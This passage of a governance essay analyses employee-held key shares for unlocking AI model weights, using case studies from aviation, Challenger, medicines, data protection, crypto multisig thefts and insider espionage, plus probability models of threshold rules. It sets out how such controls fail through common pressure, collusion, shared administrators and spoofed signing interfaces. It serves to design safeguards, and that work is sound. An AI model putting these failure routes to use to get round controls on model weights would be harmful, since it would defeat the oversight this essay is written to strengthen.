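The protections had side effects. Some certifiers and other engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, and a heated discussion could look like interference. The panel also found that FAA staff, who got on well with the certifiers, sometimes pressed them for information outside their formal role, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers. It told the FAA to stop. The House committee, however, had complained that certifiers told the agency too little. If the FAA hears only about formal findings, it could miss another problem like MCAS, but engineers may stop confiding in a colleague they regard as an informant. A keyholder relies on colleagues to tell her whether a request makes sense, so a strict rule against pressuring her could discourage them from talking to her and deprive her of some of the knowledge that made her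 worth appointing.

FAA staff also described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overruled both a certifier and the FAA team overseeing Boeing, without consulting either. Protecting certifiers from their employer does little good if the employer can negotiate with FAA managers to overrule them.

By September 2024, the FAA had agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A year later, it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most did not involve pressure on certifiers, but in one incident a Boeing employee pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the certifier had decided that the aircraft did not meet the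 standards.

So this kind of pressure continued for at least three years after Congress passed the law. The incident is also fairly good evidence that the system works, since the certifier reached an unwelcome conclusion, and the regulator found out about the pressure and sought a penalty.

### The night before Challenger

Boeing's certifiers worked on the 737 MAX for years, whereas the outcome at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, depended on one approval during one evening. In its 1986 report, the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger for President Reagan, reconstructed the events from testimony.

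On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was unusually cold for Florida. Thiokol's engineers argued in a telephone conference with NASA that the cold would slow the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it, so in practice Thiokol could stop the launch.

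Thiokol's staff in Utah asked for five minutes to confer and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said that management would have to decide, and told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

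NASA wanted Thiokol's new recommendation to launch in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued for a delay and declined to sign. His boss in Utah, vice president Joseph Kilminster, signed instead and faxed the page to Florida. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, and against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

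McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch. NASA needed Thiokol's approval, not McDonald's, so his boss, Kilminster, signed the fax instead. The same thing could happen under a rule that required "approval from the safety team" to open a model's weights, because the head of the team, or that person's manager, could approve on the team's behalf. Giving individual employees key shares would make this harder. If the launch had required a share that only McDonald held, Kilminster could not have supplied it from Utah. The managers might have dismissed McDonald and issued a new share to someone else, but they would have had trouble doing that before morning.

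Naming McDonald as the signatory might therefore have delayed the launch, but naming Lund would not have. Lund was the company's most senior engineer in the discussion, had the relevant knowledge, and had already recommended against launching, but he changed his mind within about half an hour, with his superiors in the room. He later testified that NASA had always expected Thiokol to show that it was ready to fly, whereas that night he felt he had to prove it wasn't ready. A chief executive could put a keyholder in the same position by treating her consent as the normal outcome and asking her to prove a request is improper.

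The engineers had no special protection. After McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened, Thiokol took away some of McDonald's responsibilities. The company restored them after the commission and members of Congress objected, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. He owed his reinstatement to publicity that the case received only because seven people had died.

### A signature for every batch of medicine

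European medicines law largely prevents a manager from signing in place of a specialist. Under a 2001 directive, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch complies with the manufacturing rules and the medicine's licence. The company can't sell the batch without that certificate. The company chooses the Qualified Person, who is usually an employee but sometimes a contractor. That person must have a relevant degree, such as pharmacy or chemistry, and normally at least two years' practical experience in the industry.

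Suppose a factory makes a batch of 200,000 packets of tablets and one test result falls outside the limits in the licence. The sales director has promised the packets to a wholesaler by Friday. If the Qualified Person refuses to certify the batch, neither the sales director nor the chief executive can do so, unless they are Qualified Persons themselves. The company can ask another Qualified Person, and large sites often have several. But that person takes on the same legal responsibility, and the regulator's inspectors can see in the register who certified each batch.

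That responsibility is the Qualified Person's main defence against pressure. Member states must be able to enforce these duties and may suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting them. Someone whose profession depends on the right to certify has a strong reason to refuse the sales director. The former Boeing engineer remembered the older certification system working in a similar way. But the directive does not specifically prohibit dismissing a Qualified Person for refusing a batch, so she has to rely on ordinary employment and whistleblower law.

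There seems to be little public evidence on how well this works under pressure. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often Qualified Persons refuse to certify a batch, how often the company then finds another Qualified Person to certify it, or how many people lose their jobs over a refusal. Europe's medicines are generally safe, but the signature doesn't deserve all the credit, because laboratory tests, inspections and the threat of lawsuits also contribute.

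### An officer whom the company may not punish

The data protection officer is in the opposite position, with strong protection against dismissal but no veto. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities to appoint one, along with companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. The officer, who may be an employee, advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law, and deals with the national data protection authority. Management can launch a product that the officer thinks is illegal, though guidance from Europe's data protection authorities asks it to document why it disregarded the advice.

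Article 38(3) forbids the organisation from instructing the officer on how to do the job, or dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer also reports directly to the highest level of management. Under the same guidance, penalties include a delayed promotion, the loss of a benefit that colleagues receive, and even the threat of such measures. On paper, this protects against the quiet forms of retaliation that Boeing's certifiers described.

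The article protects the officer only from punishment for doing her job, so an employer can still dismiss her for an unrelated reason or claim to have one. Leistritz, a German industrial company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the work. German law goes further than the GDPR. If a company is legally required to have a data protection officer, it can generally dismiss her only for a serious cause, whether or not the dismissal relates to her role. Leistritz argued that Germany had no right to add this protection. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a member state may do so, as long as its rules don't prevent the removal of an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the work. A German court then held the dismissal invalid.

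The extra German protection solves the problem of an employer giving one reason for a dismissal while the employee suspects another, as happened when OpenAI dismissed safety researchers. Under Article 38(3) alone, the officer would have had to link her dismissal to her data protection work. German law instead required the company to show a serious cause, and a reorganisation did not qualify.

A second ruling, in 2023, concerned X-FAB Dresden, a chipmaker that had removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court later found that chairing the works council was such a role and upheld the removal. An officer can therefore lose the post for being too close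 to staff as well as to management. Safety researchers who hold keys could face a similar objection if they unlocked the weights for their own experiments.

There is more evidence on data protection officers than on Qualified Persons, though it is mostly self-reported. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities surveyed organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 responses. Most of the officers said that they received no instructions on how to do their job and that management generally took their opinions into account. The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting duties, or did not report to top management. The answers are probably too favourable, since respondents were telling a regulator whether their organisation obeyed the law. The officers may also face less pressure than someone who can hold up a product, because management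 can ignore their advice.

### What a keyholder over weights would lack

The comparison with other industries is most useful for understanding who else can approve when an employee refuses and what the employee loses by refusing. It is weaker in other respects because the people in these cases mostly had a written standard to apply and an authority outside the company to turn to.

| Role | Standard to apply | Outside authority | Way round a refusal |
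|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing certifier | Federal safety rules | FAA | Appeal to FAA managers |
| Thiokol representative | The motor's tested temperature range | None that evening, since NASA was the customer | A superior's signature |
| Qualified Person | The medicine's licence and the manufacturing rules | National medicines regulator | Another Qualified Person |
| Data protection officer | GDPR | National data protection authority | Management can ignore the advice |
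| Keyholder over weights | Possibly none | Possibly none | Depends on who can replace her or reissue the key |

A written standard makes it easier to refuse. The Qualified Person can point to a number on a laboratory report, which the sales director then has to dispute. A keyholder who suspects that her chief executive wants a guardrail-free model for his own purposes has to argue about his motives. A company could give her written rules, such as requiring a named project and an agreed date for deleting the copy, but a leader with a pretext could satisfy both. A standard also doesn't settle every argument. McDonald pointed out that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, and the managers approved a colder launch anyway.

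An employee can take a dispute to a regulator, which can punish the company for pressuring her. Regulators also give in to pressure, as the FAA's record shows. But in the 2023–24 incident, the FAA could at least examine the aircraft and judge whether the certifier had been right about it. A keyholder who refused a lawful request might find no public body with the authority to hear her complaint or the expertise to judge it.

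The leaders in these cases also had different goals from a chief executive trying to seize power. Boeing's managers wanted to deliver aircraft on time and Thiokol's wanted to please a customer, and neither company gained from a fatal accident. An employee could therefore appeal to the company's long-term interest, even if nobody listened. That argument would not work on a leader who wanted a model without guardrails because it was dangerous.

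Mistakes in these industries also tend to come to light, because aircraft crash or patients fall ill and investigators trace who approved what. The public may never learn that a keyholder wrongly consented to a secret use of a model. And when she is right to refuse, no harm occurs, so she has no evidence to offer a chief executive who says she blocked an important test for no reason.

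## Do several employee keys amount to several independent checks?

McDonald's refusal did not stop the Challenger launch because his boss could sign instead. A company might avoid that weakness by giving keys to five employees and requiring approval from any three. An improper request would then need three bad decisions instead of one. How much safer that is depends on whether the five people decide independently.

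### From 0.9% to 8%

Suppose each keyholder would wrongly approve an improper request one time in ten. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the request passes if at least three of them make that mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chances are:

- exactly three approve: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four approve: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five approve: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

There are ten ways to choose which three people approve, and five ways to choose which four. The total probability is about 0.86%. With a single keyholder it would be 10%, so the rule reduces the probability by a factor of nearly 12.

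Now add a common pressure, an influence that moves several keyholders the same way at once. The chief executive might tell everyone, for example, that the company will collapse unless they unlock a model tonight. Suppose that there is an 8% chance of such a pressure and that all five approve when it occurs. Each keyholder is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so the chance q that she makes a mistake without the pressure has to satisfy

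0.08 + 0.92q = 0.1

which gives q ≈ 0.022. At that rate, three or more of the five make independent mistakes only about once in 10,000 requests. The chance that the improper request passes is therefore

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0801

or about 8%, more than nine times the figure for independent keyholders.

Adding employees hardly changes this:

| Rule | Independent mistakes | With an 8% common pressure |
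|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 8.01% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 8.00% |
| 11-of-21 | 0.0001% | 8.00% |

The right-hand column can't fall below 8%, because everyone approves together that often. Adding employees makes independent mistakes less likely to unlock the weights, but those mistakes were already a tiny part of the total. The figure falls further only if the pressure becomes rarer, or if the request also needs consent from someone who isn't under that pressure.

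A company that tested its keyholders one at a time could not tell whether their errors were independent, since each keyholder is wrong 10% of the time in both columns. It could instead send all five the same fake request and count how often three or more approved it. In 100 such drills, it should expect about one failure if the keyholders are independent and about eight if they are not. But a drill does not closely reproduce the pressure from a chief executive who badly wants approval.

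The 8% is invented, and real pressure seldom moves everyone. Even with the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, probably the best evidence of common pressure at an AI company, 23 employees didn't sign. Suppose the pressure makes each keyholder 70% likely to approve, with the same 10% error rate overall. An improper request then passes a 3-of-5 rule 6.8% of the time. Under an 11-of-21 rule this rises to 7.8%, because in a larger group the share who give way is more reliably close to 70%, well over half. Requiring all five keyholders to agree would cut it to 1.3%. So when pressure works on most people but not all, it helps to require a larger share of keyholders to approve, but not to add keyholders under a majority rule.

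### What colleagues have in common

Employee keyholders share some pressures that affect whether they want to refuse. They all work for one employer, which can declare that delaying an authorised request is misconduct. If they own shares in the company, bad news about it makes them all poorer at the same time. They also have the same chief executive, whom they may admire, fear or be used to obeying.

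Keyholders who are willing to refuse can still be deceived or hacked. If all five base their decision on the same briefing, one false sentence in it can mislead them all. They may also use the same kind of company laptop and the same login system. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems. The researchers told OpenAI, which says it has reduced the risk of similar attacks. If those employees had been keyholders, a hostile group with the same access could have read what they were telling each other.

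Administrators are the least visible dependency that keyholders share. If one administrator can change the approval software, that person can determine the result even when five keyholders have reviewed the request carefully. Key shares avoid this only if the holders keep them on devices that the administrator can't control.

Keyholders also tend to face these pressures at the same time. A chief executive who wants to unlock a model's weights for his own purposes can have his office write the briefing, mention the next funding round, and tell an administrator to shorten the deadline.

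A shared cause can also lead keyholders to the right decision. If a company has trained all five keyholders to refuse any request without a named project, all five may refuse a bad request. The danger is a shared cause of wrong approvals, and picking keyholders who disagree about everything would be a clumsy way to avoid it.

### One company with five of nine keys

Cryptocurrency businesses have used shared keys for years, and failures are hard to hide because money goes missing. The Ronin network, which Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity, had a "bridge" that held the funds people were using on the network. Nine validators, each a computer with its own signing key, guarded the bridge. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* quotes the network's statement that any withdrawal needed five of the nine signatures.

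Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game's community, ran another. According to the security firm Halborn, Axie DAO temporarily let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 because the network was overloaded with free transactions. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody cancelled the permission. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore still produce five signatures.

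In March 2022 attackers used the keys of five of the nine validators to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar, worth about $625 million in total. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. The other four validators could not have stopped the theft even if they had all objected, because when five of nine approvals are enough, it takes five refusals to block a withdrawal.

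Axie DAO gave its permission as an ordinary favour to a partner under strain. A keyholder at an AI company might similarly let a colleague approve requests for her while she is on holiday. If the colleague is also a keyholder, he then has two votes, and he may still have them months after she returns.

After the theft, Sky Mavis planned to have more than 100 validators, according to The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022). That would help if many separate organisations ran them, but if Sky Mavis ran most of them, breaking into one company could still be enough for another theft.

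Multichain, another service for moving assets between blockchains, split its signing key among several servers so that no single one held the whole key. But the company later said that all of these servers had been running under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police detained him in May 2023 and, according to the company, took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. In July more than $120 million left the service unexpectedly, and a week later the company announced that it was closing.

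It never became clear who moved the money in July. The key was mathematically split into pieces, but Zhaojun's account controlled the machines that held them. Once he was gone, his colleagues could not get into the servers to keep the service running. An AI company would have the same problems if five employees each had a share of the key to its weights, but all the shares sat on servers that the chief executive's office could open or shut down.

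Even a signature from another company may not be an independent check. WazirX, an Indian cryptocurrency exchange, kept funds in a wallet that required signatures from three of WazirX's five signers and from Liminal, an outside custody firm. In July 2024, WazirX lost about $235 million from that wallet. It said Liminal's interface had shown WazirX staff one transaction while they signed another. Liminal denied that its platform had been breached. If WazirX was right, its signers' approvals were not independent checks, because they all relied on the same interface.

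Many shared wallets have never lost anything, so we can't infer from these cases how often such schemes fail. The culprits also probably wanted money rather than power. But in the Ronin and Multichain cases, the number of keys was public and reassuring, and users had no easy way to learn how few people or systems controlled them.

### When employees are the danger

So far the keyholders have been people who give way to somebody else. Some employees may have plans of their own, and it is useful to separate four kinds:

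- **Espionage:** an employee secretly takes information for a foreign government or a competitor.
- **Leaking on principle:** an employee reveals information because she thinks other people ought to have it.
- **Collusion:** two or more approvers agree to permit something that the rules forbid.
- **Obstruction:** a keyholder withholds approval of a legitimate request to get something else she wants.

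It can be hard to tell espionage from ordinary theft, even after a trial. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

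In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced to one day short of 12 months in prison.

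Keys to the weights would not have stopped Ding, who took documents that he could already open at work and needed no colleague's approval to upload them. His case is still relevant to shared approval, because a second person is a weak check if a thief can get that person's help by asking for a small favour. Prosecutors said that Ding had an intern use his Google badge several times so that Ding would seem to be in the office while he was in China promoting his company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The intern may not have known why.

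In an October 2026 complaint, the US government accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. He had no authority to attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's staff found the device on September 30. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty, and the accusation is still unproven.

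Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, many of which covered possible trade secrets. They also said he had often been in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies he has any special or covert ties to that government.

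Officials spoke of a threat to national security when they announced the arrest, but the case has so far been narrower. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government. A judge released the engineer on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives a trial date of January 20, which the defence wants to postpone.

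Even if every allegation is true, extra keyholders would not have protected those meetings, because a key to the weights does not secure a conversation. A recording could also help someone attack the keyholders by revealing who they are and what a genuine request from the chief executive sounds like.

An employee who leaks on principle usually doesn't need the weights either. The people who told Axios in November about hard-to-control models at OpenAI and Anthropic were passing on what they knew. But an employee who believes that no company should have sole control of a powerful model might want to publish its weights. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a keyholder with that belief would need two others who shared it. She would be more likely to find them if the company had chosen all five keyholders from one small team that hired people for their convictions.

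### Finding an accomplice

More keys do help against collusion if the threshold also goes up. Suppose a dishonest keyholder wants to copy the weights, and each of his colleagues has an independent 2% chance of agreeing to help. Under a 2-of-5 rule, he needs one of the other four, and the chance that at least one would agree is 7.8%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, he needs two of the four, and the chance falls to 0.23%. He also has to ask more people, any of whom might report him.

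Adding keyholders *without* raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Under a 3-of-9 rule he still needs two accomplices but has eight colleagues to choose from, so the chance more than quadruples, to 1.0%. A company might make this change for an innocent reason, such as covering night shifts. Two-party rules have the same weakness if many colleagues can approve.

The 2% figure also assumes that accomplices are independent, but they often aren't. Close friends or a married couple may decide together. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that federal prosecutors charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, though an indictment is only an accusation.

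Accomplices may not know about each other. In 2022 a jury found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. US authorities accused a second employee of helping Saudi officials, but he left the country before they could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. If the accusation is true, the same government recruited two people at one company. A foreign intelligence service that did this to several keyholders would put them all under the same outside pressure, and their employer might not notice.

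### How many people should be able to say no?

In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's main network. He thought they were not competent to have them. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it for 12 days, until Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, from jail. A jury convicted him in 2010. He could lock the city out by himself because nobody else could grant access.

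Sharing a key among several people avoids this, unless the company sets the threshold so high that any one of them can block access alone, as Childs did. The table shows the effect of the threshold with five keyholders. It assumes, as before, that each wrongly approves an improper request 10% of the time. Each also has an independent 5% chance of blocking a legitimate request, because she misjudges it, can't be reached or wants something in return.

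| Rule | Refusals that block | Improper request passes, independent mistakes | Improper request passes, 8% common pressure | Legitimate request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.86% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0.001% | 8.0% | 23% |

A company that makes 100 legitimate requests a year would have about 23 of them blocked under a 5-of-5 rule, but only about one every nine years under a 3-of-5 rule. If keyholders' mistakes are independent, requiring four approvals instead of three looks reasonable for rare and dangerous actions. If the main danger is pressure that sways every keyholder, the stricter rule blocks more legitimate work and adds almost no protection. The stricter rule may still be worthwhile if the pressure sways most keyholders but not all.

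Some of the blocked requests would be for safety work. If the rule often delays that work, somebody will ask for an emergency exception, which a chief executive could later use for something else.

A high threshold also gives each keyholder something to bargain with. Suppose a company has promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and delivered much less, which is roughly what Jan Leike complained of at OpenAI. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a team member with a key could refuse every request until the company kept its promise. Many people would sympathise, but another keyholder could use the same veto to demand a promotion or the cancellation of a product he dislikes.

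One way to tell extortion from a proper refusal is to ask whether meeting the demand would make the requested action safer. It would if a keyholder refuses to open a model until the company fixes the monitoring on the test servers, but probably not if she is holding out for more computing power for her team's unrelated research. Some cases will be hard to classify, and management will be tempted to call every refusal extortion.

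Lower thresholds protect a company from a lone holdout, but not from a grievance that all the keyholders share. If a round of layoffs led all five to refuse in protest, even a 1-of-5 rule would leave the weights locked. The earlier calculation applies in reverse, because however many employees hold keys, the chance of a blocked request is at least as high as the chance of a pressure that makes them all refuse.

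### Where more employee keys help

Extra keys help most against failures that start with one or two people. The table assumes that the company raises the threshold as it adds keyholders, but keeps it low enough to be met even if a few of them refuse.

| Failure | Effect of more employee keys |
|---|---|
| One keyholder is careless or falls for a false story | Much less likely to unlock the weights |
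| One keyholder loses her share or can't be reached | Less likely to block legitimate work |
| One keyholder is a spy | He needs more accomplices, or has to deceive more colleagues |
| Two approvers collude | They fail if the rule requires a third |
| One keyholder holds out for a concession | The others can approve without her |
| The chief executive puts pressure on everyone | Almost no effect if nearly everyone gives way |
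| Everyone relies on the same false briefing or screen | Almost no effect |
| One administrator controls the approvals or the shares | No effect |
| An employee takes documents or records meetings | No effect |

The upper part of the table covers most of what security staff worry about day to day, so employee keys could be a valuable defence against theft. But a chief executive attempting insider capture has access to nearly everything in the lower part. He could even support doubling the number of employee keyholders and cite the larger number as proof that nobody could misuse the weights alone.

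## How could employee seats be made less dependent on management?

Adding employee keyholders gives little protection against a chief executive who can pressure them all. Changing who chooses them, who can remove them and what they lose by refusing may help more. Nobody appears to have published a complete version of such a design for model weights. But payment companies follow rules for staff who hold parts of cryptographic keys, German law protects elected employee representatives, and some economists want companies to choose directors by lot. How well any of these approaches would work at an AI company can only be inferred from other settings.

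### Choosing the keyholders

| Method | What it fixes | What it costs | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management appoints | Holders have the right skills and background checks | Leaders can choose allies | Payment-card keys |
| The seat goes with a safety post | The holder understands the model's dangers | Leaders fill the post and may be able to abolish it | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but for risk decisions |
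| Staff elect | Managers don't choose | Voters may support the chief executive | German works councils |
| A draw from a vetted pool | Leaders can't be sure of getting allies | Some holders will be less able | Proposals for company boards |

In the payment-card industry, management appoints the keyholders, but there are limits on who can serve together. Assessors use the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN v3.0 ROC Reporting Template* (2019) to check companies that process card PINs. Keyholders must be employees or contractors, and a manager signs each one's authorisation. To keep keyholders "free from undue influence", the members of any group large enough to rebuild the key must not all report directly to the same person, and a manager and her direct reports must not be able to rebuild it together.

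At an AI company, this rule would stop a head of research from unlocking the weights with her own team, but not a chief executive. Three employees who report to different vice presidents would satisfy the rule, even if all three vice presidents report to him.

Electing people to the employee seats would take the choice away from managers. Under the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees vote by secret ballot for the works council that represents them, and executives can neither vote nor stand. Nobody may use threats or rewards to influence the result. Fifty signatures are always enough to put forward a list of candidates, so management can't keep a critic off the ballot.

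Elections may do little to make these seats independent if employees like their chief executive. With proportional voting for three seats, a group typically needs just over a quarter of the votes to be sure of one. At OpenAI in 2023, only 3% of the staff didn't sign the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, so they would have been too few to be sure of a seat. Voters would also have trouble judging a keyholder's record, because most of the requests she had handled would be confidential, and they might instead choose someone who promised to bargain for better pay.

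Filling employee seats by lot makes it harder to win one by pleasing management or anyone else. Frey and Steiner (2014) argue that random selection leaves less room for bribery in political decisions. In *Learning from Ancient Athens*, Osterloh, Zeitoun and Frey propose choosing representatives of employees, suppliers and others on company boards this way. Zeitoun's version, described in Warwick Business School's *What did the Ancient Greeks ever do for us*, has two chambers, one chosen by lot and one elected by shareholders.

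There is a little experimental evidence for this. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues compared leaders who had won a competition with leaders chosen by lottery or by a mixture of the two. Overconfident leaders chosen partly at random were less prone to misuse their power than those chosen by competition alone, according to *Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020). But this was a laboratory experiment on leaders, and a keyholder's job is to restrain a leader. Lotteries also tend to select less able people. Research summarised by IZA, a labour economics institute, found that managers selected for their skills were significantly better than those chosen by lot.

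A company could get some of both benefits by vetting a pool of candidates and then drawing keyholders from it at random. Suppose 40 employees qualify and 10 of them are allies of the chief executive. If the company draws three, the chance that all three are allies is about 1%, and the chance that at least two are is about 15%. But if the chief executive's managers do the vetting and 30 of the 40 are allies, those chances rise to 41% and 85%. Outside keyholders would therefore need to control who enters the pool as well as the draw.

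### Who can take a key away

German law makes it unusually hard to dismiss an elected employee representative. A works council can object when an employer dismisses an ordinary employee, but the dismissal takes effect anyway, according to Kliemt.blog (2019), a German employment law blog. An employer can dismiss a works council member only for a reason serious enough to justify "extraordinary" dismissal, and only if the council consents or a labour court overrules its refusal. Her protection lasts for up to a year after she leaves office, according to Taylor Wessing's *10 pitfalls when dealing with works councils in Germany* (2025). A similar rule covers any transfer that would cost her the seat, unless she agrees to it. In Austria, an employer generally needs a court's consent before dismissing a works council member, according to USP's *Legal status of members of the Works Council*.

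The German rule would help a keyholder mainly because her employer would have to win the dispute before dismissing her. Most whistleblower laws help only after an employee has lost her job.

An AI company in the United States could promise something similar by contract, with its outside keyholders in place of the works council. But American courts seldom force an employer to keep someone on, so the contract would need technical support. If only the outside keyholders can cancel an employee's key share and issue a new one, she keeps her share even if the leadership closes her team, moves her to another job or dismisses her. This combination is an inference, and no AI company is known to use it.

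Protecting employee keyholders from removal by management would also protect one who turned out to be a spy. The company could suspend her at once and count her share as a refusal until the outside keyholders decided whether to remove her. Under a 5-of-7 rule, five of the other six would then have to approve any request, so the leadership could not get a request through by suspending people who might refuse it. Germany lets the employer, a trade union or a quarter of the eligible voters ask a labour court to remove a works council member for serious neglect of duty.

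How a keyholder is replaced matters as much as how she can be removed. When a German works council member leaves, her seat normally goes to the next unelected candidate from the same list, who probably has similar views. An AI company that chose keyholders by lot could draw substitutes at the same time. Either method would keep a manager from taking the place of a keyholder who refuses, as happened at Thiokol, where a superior signed in place of the engineer who refused.

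A fixed term that can't be renewed removes another source of pressure, the hope of reappointment. Germany's four-year term may be too long for an AI company, because the workforce can change so quickly. Anthropic's grew more than fivefold in 21 months. German law itself requires an early election if, two years after the last one, the workforce has grown or shrunk by half (and by at least 50 people).

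Replacing a keyholder creates a security problem because the old one may remember her share or have copied it. The PCI Security Standards Council therefore forbids giving someone a new share if she could combine it with one she held earlier to rebuild the key. In the 2-of-3 example from the beginning, the secret was 7 and the shares were 10, 2 and 5. A company could keep the secret but change the slope, for example from 3 to 5, which would make the new shares 1, 6 and 0.

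An old share then can't be combined with a new one to recover the key. The first keyholder's old 10 and the third keyholder's new 0 lie on a line that gives 4, not 7. But two former keyholders who kept their old shares, 10 and 5, can still work out 7. To prevent this, the company has to change the key, encrypt the weights again and destroy every copy that the old key opens.

### What to pay someone who may refuse

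A member of a German works council gets no extra pay for the post, but the employer must give her time off for it without loss of earnings. During her term and for a year afterwards, her pay can't fall below that of comparable colleagues. This helps against quieter forms of retaliation, such as withholding raises. At an AI company, the comparison would have to include new share awards, since a manager could otherwise keep an employee's salary in line with her colleagues' but give her no more stock.

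A keyholder's existing shares are a separate problem. The hypothetical keyholder in the equity discussion had $4 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested shares. She faced a 25% risk of dismissal for refusing, and blocking the action would cut the share price by 5%. The table applies three possible remedies to her case, none of which appears in a published proposal for keyholders. As before, it leaves out lost salary.

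| Arrangement | Expected cost if her refusal decides the outcome | If enough others consent anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1,062,500 | $750,000 |
| All her shares vest when she takes the seat | $350,000 | $0 |
| $3 million in severance if the company dismisses her after a refusal | $312,500 | $0 |
| $7 million in cash replaces her shares | $0 | $0 |

Severance could give a keyholder who already plans to leave a reason to refuse a reasonable request, because she would collect $3 million if dismissed and lose it if she resigned. Vesting her shares early avoids this, but she could then take the seat and leave the next day with all of them. The company could make her wait for the shares until the end of her term, as long as she would still get them if dismissed.

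Paying employees in these seats in cash instead of shares removes the most pressure but may put off good candidates. OpenAI's reported valuation rose by almost half during 2026, which would have turned $7 million in its shares into about $10.3 million. A company could offer more cash to make up for missing such gains. But if the seat pays much better than an ordinary job, people will want to please whoever awards it.

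### Former employees and people on loan

Some keys could go to former employees, who know the company well but no longer depend on it for a salary. They may still own shares, though, and their knowledge goes out of date. Anthropic has grown so fast that someone who left at the end of 2024 would have worked with fewer than one in five of the people there in September 2026.

What a former employee knows about current tests may be useless within weeks, but her sense of how the chief executive behaves under pressure could last for years. Regular briefings would help, but they would need to come from someone other than the leadership. A company might also have good reason to reject former staff as keyholders if they now work for a competitor.

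An outside employer could instead lend someone to the company. A university, for example, might send a researcher for two years, keep paying her and guarantee her old job. She would see current work, much as METR's embedded evaluators do, and she would lose little if the company dismissed her. She might still hope for a job offer from the company, and the university might rely on research grants from it. Both ideas are inferences, although the payment-card rules do allow contractors to hold key shares.

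### Seven keys and a copy for a new site

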